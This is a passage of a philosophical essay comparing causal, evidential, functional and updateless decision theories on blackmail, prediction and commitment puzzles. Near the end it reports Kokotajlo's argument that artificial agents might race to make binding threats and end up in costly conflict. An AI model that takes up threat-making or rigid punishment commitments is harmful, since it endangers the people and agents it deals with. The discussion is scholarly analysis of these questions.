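EDT cannot be defended here as it usually is in the smoking problem, by arguing that the smoker can already feel the craving and so learns nothing more from lighting up. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT pays the termite letter even if he knows himself perfectly and is nearly sure that he will pay. He is then nearly sure that his house is sound, but refusing would still mean termites, so he prefers to pay. Only complete certainty that he won't pay would stop him, and EDT could not then evaluate paying, because it cannot assign a value to an act with a probability of zero.

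The termite letter is fair by the standard of Yudkowsky and Soares, who call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it. The sender does not care why the householder pays, and a follower of EDT who refused would be as safe from her as anyone else. A defender of EDT might still complain that anyone can invent a predictor who preys on the followers of one theory. A predictor who hated CDT, for example, could ruin everyone who followed it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that punishing people for the theory they hold would prove nothing, and they admit that they have no formal definition of fairness.

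A more promising approach is to have EDT evaluate policies before the letter arrives. At that stage, being a payer is no evidence about termites or scandals, so the two policies have the average losses in the table and refusing is much better news. A follower of this version refuses to pay in both the letter case and the Mechanical Blackmail. But this version only removes correlations that the letter creates. Suppose stubborn people tend to buy old houses, so that 2 percent of refusers have termites and only 1 percent of payers do. Before any letter comes, a payer can expect to lose $10,990 and a refuser $20,000. A policy of paying is now the better news, although adopting it would not rid any house of termites. The defender can answer, as in the smoking case, that the householder already knows how stubborn he is and learns nothing more about his house from his policy. That answer may well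 be right here, but a follower of FDT or CDT does not need it.

Another reply, also made about counterfactual mugging, is that the victim may exist only in a simulation that the researcher runs to make her forecast. The researcher would run the simulation whether or not there was a scandal, so a message received there is no evidence of a scandal.

Suppose there is a chance *s* that the researcher makes her prediction in this way, and that the agent cares about what the real agent loses. Real messages reach refusers only 0.4 percent of the time, so even a small *s* makes it likely that a refuser who sees a message is in a simulation. With *s* at 1 percent, refusing has an expected loss of about $43 million, compared with about $100 million for paying. A follower of EDT would refuse as long as *s* was above roughly 0.2 percent. In the counterfactual mugging, the simulation argument's answer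 depended on the number of simulations, but here one simulation is enough, and more would strengthen the case for refusing.

This reply is weak because it depends on the researcher's methods. She might prove what the agent will do by reading its source code without running it, or predict what a person will do from notes on how he has behaved. A victim who knew she used one of these methods could be sure that he was real. He would then face the original argument for paying again, although the letter would be just as poor a reason to pay as before.

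The philosopher David Lewis famously accused followers of EDT of managing the news, meaning that they choose acts for what the acts would indicate and not for what they would bring about. He had in mind Newcomb's problem, where they take one box. Isaacs and Levinstein, who are also critics of EDT, accept the charge but think the example is wrong. Followers of FDT also take one box, for reasons that have nothing to do with good news, so taking one box cannot be the fault in itself. Isaacs and Levinstein think the fault shows more clearly when someone pays to tamper with a signal.

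In their example, captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to free a man called John or torture him. They put him in a cell for two rounds and show him a light in each. If he is going to be tortured, the light is red 90 percent of the time and green otherwise. If he is going to be freed, the percentages are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that the light in any later round is also red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red.

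John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, there is a 90 percent chance that he faces torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first, which makes it weaker evidence of torture. In one version, which Isaacs and Levinstein designed to avoid disputes about how to reason with memory loss, the chance falls to about 86.7 percent. A follower of EDT therefore pays. But the captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, half the time. Payers see 1.09 red lights on average and non-payers see 1.00, so paying only makes red lights slightly more common and each one slightly weaker evidence of torture.

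Isaacs and Levinstein think the termite letter supports the same charge, but less strongly than John's case does. John's case needs no predictor, only his knowledge of how he behaves, and he pays directly to spoil a signal. Defenders of EDT often ask why followers of CDT end up poorer in Newcomb's problem if they are so clever, but followers of EDT end up poorer in the cell and letter cases. Isaacs and Levinstein allow in a footnote that EDT might escape the charge if it required a choice to remain the best one once the chooser knew he was going to make it. They doubt that this requirement is sound, partly because it forbids every option in some problems.

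Between them, the cases separate the three relations:

| Case | Earlier fact | Does the choice cause it? | Is the choice evidence about it? | Does it subjunctively depend on the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail, letter in hand | that the blackmailer sent the letter | no | no, he has already seen it | yes |
| Retro Blackmail | what the copy would do | no | yes | yes |
| Termite letter | whether there are termites | no | yes | no |

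Only the final column matches the policy with the lower average loss in all three cases. This is a good reason to take subjunctive dependence seriously, but it doesn't settle whether the victim can be said to control anything in the past.

### Control over a prediction already made

Soares and Levinstein say that an agent "controls" the output of its own algorithm, and therefore also the output of the same algorithm when somebody else runs it. Critics can object that this is a delusion, because the victim seems to think he has power over a mathematical function and over something that happened yesterday. If FDT does well in a few chosen puzzles, perhaps those puzzles happen to reward the delusion.

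Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an argument from parity. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, so the victim can perform only one act. A follower of CDT still imagines performing each of several acts and chooses the one with the best effects, and people don't consider him deluded for it. A follower of FDT likewise imagines his decision function giving each of several outputs, although it can give only one. They argue that any principled objection to the claim that he controls this function also applies to the claim that a follower of CDT controls his act.

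The idea that an agent can control something without physically influencing it seems less strange in an example with twins. Imagine that an artificial agent and an exact copy of it run on identical computers in separate buildings, receive the same inputs, and each have a whiteboard. Whatever the agent writes on its board, the copy writes the same words on its own. The agent has no physical influence on the other building, but it can get any sentence it likes onto the other board by writing it on its own. This is still true if the copy received those inputs a day earlier, in which case the agent would be settling today what the copy wrote yesterday.

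This does not mean that it can change the past. The copy wrote one thing, and the words on the board never changed. But nobody can change the future of a deterministic world in that sense either, because only one future was ever going to happen. People still say they control whether they have a sandwich for lunch, since they will have one if they decide to. If that is enough for control over the future, it is hard to say why the same kind of link to the past should not count.

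The example is awkwardly symmetrical. The copy could equally say that it controls the agent, and a blackmailer who has predicted payment could say that her prediction settles what the victim will do. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid having to choose which side controls the other by making both depend on a function that both compute. They say they use the function only to simplify the explanation, and they take no position on whether functions exist in any deeper sense. They need only the weaker claim that it is a mistake to imagine the result of a calculation changing in one place while the result of the same calculation stays fixed in the other.

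We can test that claim by imagining practice rounds with play money. Before each round, the victim decides how he would respond to a letter, and a letter comes only if he decides to pay. The blackmailer anticipates even his last-minute changes of mind. After a few hundred rounds, he would probably feel that he controlled whether she wrote. If he practised with the termite letter, he would find that his decisions changed how often letters came but not how often he had termites. The test is less convincing with a blackmailer who judges people by their faces. She might guess correctly about a frightened man with real money at stake but be very bad at predicting the whims of someone playing a game. Her prediction would then be correlated with his choice when the money was real, but practice would leave him feeling much less as though he controlled it.

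Soares and Levinstein also describe a case, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, where ignoring the link between a choice and a prediction of it seems plainly foolish. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Long ago, Death predicted whether the man would stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in the city he predicted. His predictions are never wrong. A stranger offers to sell the man a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so letting it decide where to go would give the man a 50 percent chance of living. He values living at $1,000.

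A follower of CDT keeps his dollar. He treats Death's location as independent of his own choice, so at least one of the cities always seems to offer him an even chance or better, worth at least $500. The coin also offers an even chance, but is worth only $499 after its price. He declines it and dies, though he knew all along that he was certain to die without it. Soares and Levinstein direct the example at two versions of CDT and do not rule out that another version would buy the coin. Still, the example is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, because nobody is rewarding irrational people and the man goes wrong by relying on a chance of survival that he does not believe he has.

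The parity argument is effective against anyone who rejects FDT because a function can have only one output. It is weaker if human choices are not fully determined, since a different act is then physically possible while a different answer to the same calculation remains impossible. The argument also does not show that the two theories are equally well worked out, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that FDT has the less secure foundations.

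### If a function had a different output

To use CDT, the victim needs to know what his acts would cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a detailed account of how to learn this from observation and experiment, and how to calculate the effects of an intervention from known causes. FDT requires the victim to know what would be different if his decision function had a different output, and there is no comparable account of how to work that out. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

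If a function returns "refuse" for a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Asking what would have happened if it had returned "pay" therefore seems to be asking about an impossibility, like asking what else would be true if that sum were 3159. Philosophers call such questions counterpossibles, though the usual term in the literature on FDT is "logical counterfactuals". They are difficult to answer because, once we suppose that one fact of arithmetic is false, it is not obvious which others we may keep.

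Yudkowsky and Soares found that the problem remains if the victim instead asks what would happen if he used a different decision function. The blackmailer predicted the function he actually uses. If he imagines using another while her prediction stays the same, he loses the relevant connection between his function and her prediction. If he imagines her prediction changing as well, he must suppose that his actual function behaves in a way it does not, which returns him to the impossible question he was trying to avoid.

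Soares and Fallenstein tried a method based on formal proof. A program lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the policies and searches for a proof that the outcome follows if the agent adopts that policy. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are no loss, a loss of $100 million and a loss of $150 million. The program finds no proof that paying leads to no loss, but it finds one for refusing, because the researcher's copy of the agent would also refuse and she would leave the agent alone. The program therefore returns "refuse", and nobody has to tell it where in the world the copies of the agent are.

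The method fails for some very simple agents. Suppose an agent's program is a single instruction to refuse. It is then easy to prove that the agent does not pay. In standard logic, a false assumption implies anything, so it is also possible to prove that *if* the agent pays, it loses nothing. If the program evaluating the agent checks paying first, it will find that proof and return "pay". Soares and Fallenstein report that this cannot happen when the program evaluates itself, because if it could prove that it would not choose a certain policy, it would choose that policy, and the proof would be wrong. They regard this as a trick that leaves the underlying question open, and in 2014 they were not sure that the question had a meaningful answer.

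Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from unproved conjectures, even though some of these must be false and hence impossible. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and at working out how the prediction would differ if they were disposed to act differently. A follower of FDT needs only this narrower skill. In the Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer's prediction matches the victim's choice by stipulation, so the victim can fill in his two hypothetical worlds without a general theory.

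A real victim would have to decide whether a particular blackmailer's forecast depends on his decision or only happens to agree with it. Soares and Levinstein concede that FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are and a theory of logical counterfactuals, and that it had neither when they wrote. A blackmailer who has known the victim for 20 years and imagines him opening the envelope probably reasons somewhat as he does. Another might send letters to bankers because 95 percent of bankers pay. Her forecast that a particular banker will pay is likely to be correct, but she hasn't modeled him and would have written to him even if he were one of the few who refuse.

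## Whether to refuse once the threat has arrived

Suppose the victim is certain that the blackmailer's forecast depended on his decision, but her letter has arrived and he must now choose whether to pay. In the Mechanical Blackmail, she has already started her program, so he loses $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses. Nobody else will learn what he did, so refusing won't discourage other blackmailers. His willingness to refuse could have protected him only by stopping her from sending the letter, and she has already sent it, so refusing now would lose him $999,000 more than paying and bring him no benefit in return.

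The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends paying in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. In his version of the problem, Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's. Donald can pay her to keep quiet, or he can expose her as a blackmailer, which would make his own secret public and hurt them both. Paying is better for him, and she knows it, so she has a reason to blackmail him. If she knew that he would expose them both, she would leave him alone. Schwarz accepts that Donald would be better off if he were known to be irrational, but he doesn't think this makes exposing her rational.

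Schwarz then lowers the price to $1 and supposes that exposure would ruin the victim. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, and the victim is sure he will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". People who refuse may seldom receive threats, but this victim has already received one and can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

The low price makes refusing look absurd, but it also limits when FDT recommends refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT favours refusing a $1 demand only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. A follower of FDT would also pay a less accurate blackmailer. Schwarz admits his verdict isn't much of an objection by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would call the payer irrational, and neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

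Schwarz also explains why refusing can seem right. People care about things other than money, and a proud person may prefer ruin to giving in. In the Mechanical Blackmail, a follower of CDT would refuse if he minded the injury to his pride more than losing another $999,000. A blackmailer who could see this would leave him alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favoured such feelings for this reason, so we can explain why people admire defiance without changing our theory of rational choice.

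Critics reply that Schwarz has changed the problem, since the original victim cares only about the losses in the story. They are right that a proud victim's refusal is no evidence of what a victim without pride should do. But Schwarz's explanation weakens the appeal to intuition, because readers who approve of refusing may be imagining a victim with some pride.

### Knowingly choosing the worse outcome

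MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Someone who is certain of his situation and of what each option would bring him should choose the option with the best outcome. Expected utility helps people choose under uncertainty, and this person has none. A victim who knows he will lose either $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing should therefore pay.

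MacAskill's main example involves a prediction but no threat. A man must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if he takes that box he will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected him to take the right one, and she left him a note saying so. If she had expected him to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The man is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict his choices again. Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 and live, while a follower of FDT, according to MacAskill, takes the left box despite the bomb.

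FDT gives this advice only if the predictor considered what the man would do after reading such a note. A policy of taking the right box then costs him $100 almost every time, while taking the left box costs him nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, in which case he burns to death. Taking the left box is the better policy unless he thinks that death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. This is the same comparison as in the blackmail case, with a demand of $100 and a harm of death.

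*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an online essay defending FDT, replies that MacAskill has only made the outcomes more extreme. His case does have a familiar structure, but it is reasonable to test a principle on extreme cases. Someone who would refuse the blackmailer but pay to avoid the bomb needs to explain the difference.

The essay's better argument is that followers of CDT also pass up money they could easily have had. It uses the philosopher Jack Spencer's game, in which a player takes one of three boxes. Box 3 always contains $40. If an accurate predictor expects the player to take Box 3, she puts $50 in each of Boxes 1 and 2. If she expects him to take Box 1 or Box 2, she leaves that box empty and puts $100 in the other. Boxes 1 and 2 always contain $100 between them, so a follower of CDT always values at least one of them at $50 or more. He therefore never takes the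 $40, and he almost always ends up with nothing. Now suppose that before the prediction he can choose between playing this game and receiving $10. He foresees how he would play, so he takes the $10, although he could have entered the game and taken the $40 in Box 3.

A follower of FDT plays and takes the $40. A defender of CDT might answer that the player could resolve beforehand to take Box 3 and keep to it, but then he has no grounds for objecting to a victim who resolves to refuse and does so. The example shows that a theory can obey Guaranteed Payoffs and still lead people to pass up $40 for $10. It does not refute the principle, because a player choosing among the boxes doesn't know what the first two contain.

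### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Schwarz and MacAskill can agree that it is good to be someone who refuses blackmail. MacAskill points out that we can evaluate acts, characters, dispositions or rules, and that the best disposition can lead to an act that isn't the best available. On this view, the victim may have good reason to become someone who refuses, and still act irrationally when he refuses.

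Philosophers writing about nuclear deterrence had already debated this gap. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would detect a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka argues that it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. We usually judge an intention by the act intended, but this intention also affects the enemy, and if it deters the attack, the nation never retaliates. A victim's resolve to refuse can likewise deter a blackmailer, in which case the victim never has to act on it.

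Kavka also argues that a leader who is both rational and moral could not form this intention, because he would know he had conclusive reasons not to act on it. A victim has a similar difficulty if he thinks paying would be rational once the letter arrived. He may want to resolve to refuse, but he can foresee having no reason to keep his resolution.

Kavka later removed the morality from the problem in his toxin puzzle, which *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) discusses at length. A rich scholar will put $1,000,000 in a man's bank account at midnight if he believes the man intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make the man miserably ill for a day. By morning, the money is either in his account or not, and drinking will only make him ill. Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, which makes the intention hard to form. Gauthier thinks the man should form the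 intention and then drink. He judges a way of deliberating by all its effects on a person's life, including the opportunities a person gets by being someone who deliberates that way.

But Gauthier does not think people should carry out every intention that was worth forming. According to MacIntosh (2022), he holds that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. The man who drinks the toxin meets this condition, because being rich and ill for a day is better than being neither. People who carry out failed threats usually don't meet it. Gauthier imagines a farmer who threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the farmer worse off than maintaining the lane alone, which is what he would have done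 if he had never made the threat. Gauthier had defended carrying out failed deterrent threats, but he later withdrew the defence. He makes an exception for a threat that belongs to a wider policy, if the policy's benefits outweigh the harm of carrying out the threat.

Gauthier says little about victims, except that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to someone who makes them. But we can apply Gauthier's condition to a refuser who receives the Mechanical Blackmail letter by mistake. Keeping to his policy costs him $1,000,000, whereas without it he would have lost only $1,000. He should therefore pay unless the policy saves him from more than 999 other $1,000 demands. He can work this out in advance, so he cannot sincerely resolve to refuse if there is only one blackmailer, and a blackmailer who predicts accurately will expect him to pay.

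*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* presents Gauthier's view as a possible middle position. Someone who follows it leaves the extra $1,000 behind even when he can see $1,000,000 in the other box, because he is still much richer than he would have been without the commitment. But he pays $100 to avoid the bomb. Gauthier accepts the drawback that a rational person could not sincerely threaten to do something disastrous, even if the threat might protect him from serious misfortune.

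In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) answers a companion essay by Gauthier with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out her threats, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. He protects himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut.

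Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore even this threat, because it had been rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. He later allowed people to abandon a disposition if acquiring it had made their lives worse overall. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the disposition has already saved the man's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man's life has still gone better because he became a threat-ignorer, so on Gauthier's revised view he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit sees no reason why he should, since the man has already had the benefit and won't lose it by giving her the coconut.

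Parfit thinks a useful disposition can have irrational acts as side effects. He describes a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber will see that threats against him are pointless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug, but this doesn't make it rational to burn the manuscripts.

The blackmail case differs from the robbery in that the blackmailer forecasts what the victim will do with her letter. The robber saw the man take the drug, so burning the manuscripts does nothing to deter him. If the victim of blackmail would overcome his disposition at the last moment and pay, an accurate blackmailer will have foreseen it and threatened him. One participant in a recent forum discussion suspected that some people praise FDT strategically and would abandon it in a real emergency. That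 strategy might work against a blackmailer who judges people by reputation, but it would fail against one who predicts their choices accurately. The victim therefore can't plan to pay and still be protected as a refuser. Parfit can accept this and still say that refusing would be irrational.

### Average results in fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by how well their followers do. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, where a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave in it. On average, refusers do better than payers if the blackmailer threatens few enough refusers by mistake.

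Schwarz agrees that FDT can do better on average if we count everyone, including those who never receive a letter. But among people who do receive one, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000. He would rather test theories on a wide range of decision problems without asking how people came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right one.

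*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* likens the second comparison to a bet that wins $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails, with the stipulation that it will land tails. We wouldn't criticise a gambler for taking that bet. But the gambler doesn't know how the coin will land, whereas the victim has read the letter. The analogy works only if the victim should decide as though he hadn't read it, and Schwarz denies that he should.

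Schwarz also thinks that the definition of a fair problem favours FDT. A follower of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the chooser can't control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. FDT has the advantage if the word means subjunctive dependence, but followers of the other theories have no reason to accept that reading.

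MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares were researchers, published a conversation in 2017 in which Soares defends the standard. He says Newcomb's problem rewards people for what they do, regardless of which theory led them to do it. If we can't criticise CDT for choosing badly there, he argues, we can't criticise any theory for any choice, since its followers could always say the theory left them no alternative. This is a good answer to the complaint that the predictor is punishing followers of CDT, but it doesn't settle whether the contents of a box, or the arrival of a letter, count as a result of the agent's choice.

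Schwarz describes another case where followers of FDT seem to do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable, although he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same decision and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. A follower of CDT in the same position remains childless and lives happily. Defenders of FDT reply that this man's father should also have followed CDT, in which case the man would probably not exist. This makes the comparison more even, but FDT's advantage is then over people who were never born.

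### Whether the victim is real and whether the letter is possible

A victim might also refuse because he may be only a simulation that the blackmailer is running to predict his response. Suppose she simulates everyone once. If she never makes a mistake, any refuser who seems to be holding a letter is a simulation. If she wrongly threatens 0.09 percent of refusers, then for every 10,000 refusers there are 10,000 simulated readings of the letter and nine real ones. A refuser who seems to be holding a letter could then be more than 99.9 percent confident that he was simulated, but the nine real refusers would reason the same way and lose $1,000,000 each.

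As with the termite letter, this argument fails if the victim knows that the blackmailer worked only from notes. A reader commenting on Schwarz's post quotes a LessWrong commenter who proposes a version without simulations. The story leaves open whether the victim is real or hypothetical, and the LessWrong commenter says that the victim's decision determines which he is. If he pays, he is almost certainly real, but if he refuses, he is probably in a situation that never happened. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical, which seems right. We can study a policy by considering situations that never arise, but someone who has received a blackmail letter has no reason to think he is in one of them.

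Soares makes a stronger argument in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a conversation published by MIRI. He imagines an agent that can take either $1 or $100. It has supposedly learned that it will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray strikes its brain, in which case it will also have a $1,000 hospital bill. An EDT agent takes the $1, because taking the $100 would be evidence of the cosmic ray. A CDT agent takes the $100, which shows that the information was false. Soares thinks that in every decision, an agent chooses well by making worse outcomes impossible.

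Soares applies the idea to the termite letter, but it also works in the Mechanical Blackmail problem. The blackmailer predicts how the victim would respond to a letter before she sends one. If he would refuse, a perfect predictor can't send it, because that would mean she had wrongly predicted he would pay. In Soares's words, forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked". The victim never has a letter to refuse, because the blackmailer foresees that he would refuse it.

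This is a good reply if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, because no refuser ever receives a letter or loses the $1,000,000 that Schwarz warns about. When a commenter made this point, Schwarz answered that his examples involved predictors who could make mistakes. Against such a predictor, Soares's reply doesn't help a refuser who has received a letter. The blackmailer wrongly predicted that he would pay, so he can refuse without contradiction, and her program then publishes the information. Soares allows that a decision may make a bad outcome very unlikely without making it impossible, but this refuser already knows that the unlikely outcome has happened. He can defend his refusal only by saying that his policy does better on average.

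### FDT as a theory of commitment

A recent proposal in online discussions would allow Schwarz to be right about which acts are rational and defenders of FDT to be right about how people should bind their future selves. The first question would belong to decision theory and the second to FDT, renamed "commitment theory". Both sides agree that a victim should commit himself to refusing if he can do so before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Under the proposal, everyone should resolve now to act in any future situation as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act. Someone who has made this resolution can refuse blackmail without claiming that refusing is rational or that his choice affects the past. Soares says that he has made a commitment of this kind, and that followers of CDT should agree to it for problems that begin in the future.

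This would explain why people who disagree about the letter agree about preparing for it. But it assumes that people can bind themselves just by deciding to. In one forum exchange, a defender of CDT observed that these examples often don't let a follower of CDT bind himself by a mental act, yet let people decide to follow FDT, which would bind them in the same way. The complaint is fair, because if a resolution is enough, CDT recommends making one, and if it isn't, resolving to follow FDT won't protect anyone either.

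The proposal also has trouble with predictions made before the resolution. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher works from code that she copied before the agent could commit itself, and a follower of CDT sees no benefit in committing itself afterwards. Soares uses this case to argue for following FDT in full. The proposal's author replies that nobody is likely to have predicted an ordinary person closely enough before his resolution for this to matter. That is probably true of people, but the two theories can still give different advice.

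They also differ over a victim who had never thought about blackmail before he opened the letter. He has no commitment to keep, so if he follows CDT, he pays. Telling him to do what he would have committed to if he had thought about it means telling him to refuse because of a commitment he never made, and Schwarz could object to this just as he objects to FDT. The proposal gives people a good reason to prepare for blackmail, but it doesn't show that an unprepared victim should refuse.

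### Which standpoint counts

Another critic of FDT wrote in a recent forum post that decision theories are about which choices are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable. A reader accused him of winning the argument by definition. Defining the subject this way doesn't settle whether the victim should pay. The two sides disagree about whether a rational act is the best one given everything the victim knows when he acts, or the one prescribed by the policy that looked best at some earlier time. The victim should pay by the first standard, but by the second he should refuse if the blackmailer predicts accurately enough.

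*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* questions why the victim's judgement after opening the letter should automatically override his earlier judgement. He is the same person at both times, and people who follow their earlier judgement do better in general. Someone who favours paying can reply that the later self is the one who has to choose, and that he knows more than the earlier self did.

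Anyone who prefers an earlier standpoint also has to say how early it should be. Gauthier concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that a person's life will be expected to go best as judged from every point in time. In the earlier coin example, the threatener shows her victim that the coin has landed heads, and she would have threatened him on tails only if she predicted that he would pay on heads. Before the toss, refusing on heads is the better policy, with an average loss of 75 instead of 100. After the toss but still before the threat, he knows that she will threaten him whatever his policy is, so he should plan to pay 100 and avoid losing 150. A victim who judges his refusal from an earlier standpoint must therefore decide how much of what he now knows to ignore.

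## Threateners who do not respond to refusal

People who disagree about whether the victim should compare acts or policies can still agree about some threats. Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail stops making predictions and sends her letter to everyone in the telephone book. Refusing no longer deters her, and paying loses less under either comparison, so followers of CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all pay.

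She can afford to do this only if fewer than about one person in 1,000 refuses. Threats that are cheap to carry out stay profitable even when many more people refuse. Alice gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $500 each time she presses her button, so she could threaten everybody and still profit if more than a third of them paid. If most people pay, a policy of refusing gives no protection, because Alice doesn't need to find out who would refuse.

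### Becoming unresponsive on purpose

Threateners may also make themselves unresponsive because they benefit from it. The Baron leaves the Countess alone if he expects her to refuse. But if she knew that he would blackmail her whatever he expected, she would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she would have a reason to pay. He therefore has a reason to stop taking her policy into account and to make sure she knows it. He might give a servant sealed orders to publish unless she pays, and then leave the country.

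The Countess can ask whether the Baron would have given these orders if he had expected her to refuse, just as she could ask whether he would have taught himself to love scandal. If he would not have, the Baron responds to her refusal even though the servant he sent does not. The same distinction matters to a driver who sees a boulder rolling onto the road. He should swerve if it has come loose from a hillside. But if a man rolls boulders onto the road to make drivers swerve through his toll gate, a driver known not to swerve may meet fewer of them.

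Often the target won't know which kind of threatener she faces. A threatener who would threaten even a known refuser does a refuser the same damage as a predictor who makes a mistake, so the same limit applies. If all threateners threaten payers, refusing is better only when the proportion who would also threaten a known refuser is below D/H. In the Mechanical Blackmail the limit is 0.1 percent, so if one blackmailer in 500 would have sent the letter regardless, a policy of paying loses less, even though the other 499 send letters only because people pay. Those 499 also have good reason to pretend that they would have sent the letter regardless.

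### Which side adapts

The Baron can turn the Countess's argument against her. If she refuses only because she expects threateners to leave refusers alone, he has a reason to ignore her refusal, just as she has a reason to ignore his sealed orders. Each wants what Yudkowsky called the superior epistemic vantage, in which one person's policy is fixed and the other makes the best of it. With the Baron's payoffs first, the possibilities are:

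| | Her refusal is fixed | She adapts |
|---|---|---|
| His blackmail is fixed | −100, −100 | 10, −10 |
| He adapts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning neither person could gain by changing alone. He prefers the one in which he blackmails her and she pays, and she prefers the one in which her refusal is fixed and he leaves her alone. If both insist on the outcome they prefer, he exposes the affair and each loses 100.

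In the table, if the Baron is going to adapt anyway, she gets 0 whether or not she has committed to refusing. If he isn't, committing leaves her 90 worse off. Committing is worthwhile only because it may make him adapt.

Victims might have an advantage because they can help each other hold out, and because the Baron can always get 0 by leaving the Countess alone. But threateners have advantages too. Alice risks $500 to gain $1,000, while Bob has to risk another $9,000 to save $1,000, so she can misjudge him far more often than he can misjudge her before the risk stops being worth taking.

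### Commitment races

Readers of Armstrong's post about the Baron had already noticed that whoever commits first seems to win. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) asks what happens when both sides know this. He considers agents who care only about the consequences of their choices, not about how those choices arose. Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, but when the stakes are high or they will not meet again, each wants to commit before the other does.

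Whether one side commits "before" the other depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time of committing, not on clock time, because a commitment has no influence on someone who hasn't learned of it. This makes ignorance an advantage, since someone who studies his opponent carefully may find out that she has already committed herself, which gives him a reason to give in that he would have been better off without.

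In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same and they crash. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meant commitments could end this way. He imagines two artificial agents that have each resolved to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable accounts of a fair division. The first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the second gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

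The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can differ a good deal. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and the first has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most he could get. Those maximums are $50 and $100, so each gets two thirds of his, or about $33 and $67. If the first person has sworn to fight anyone who leaves him less than $50, and the second has sworn to fight anyone who leaves him less than $67, they will fight, and each will believe the other is making an unfair demand.

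Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might not avoid this problem even if they see it coming, because each gains by committing while the others are still thinking, though all would benefit from thinking longer first. He doesn't claim to be certain that the problem is serious. People are partly safe from it because they are bad at binding themselves. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he hadn't really been able to commit himself.

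### Why updatelessness does not decide who yields

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't need to make a binding commitment before its opponent does, because it already acts on the policy that was best before it learned anything. Two such agents may still threaten each other, though some people conclude that they wouldn't. The best policy depends on what an agent believed before it learned anything, and the two agents may have believed different things.

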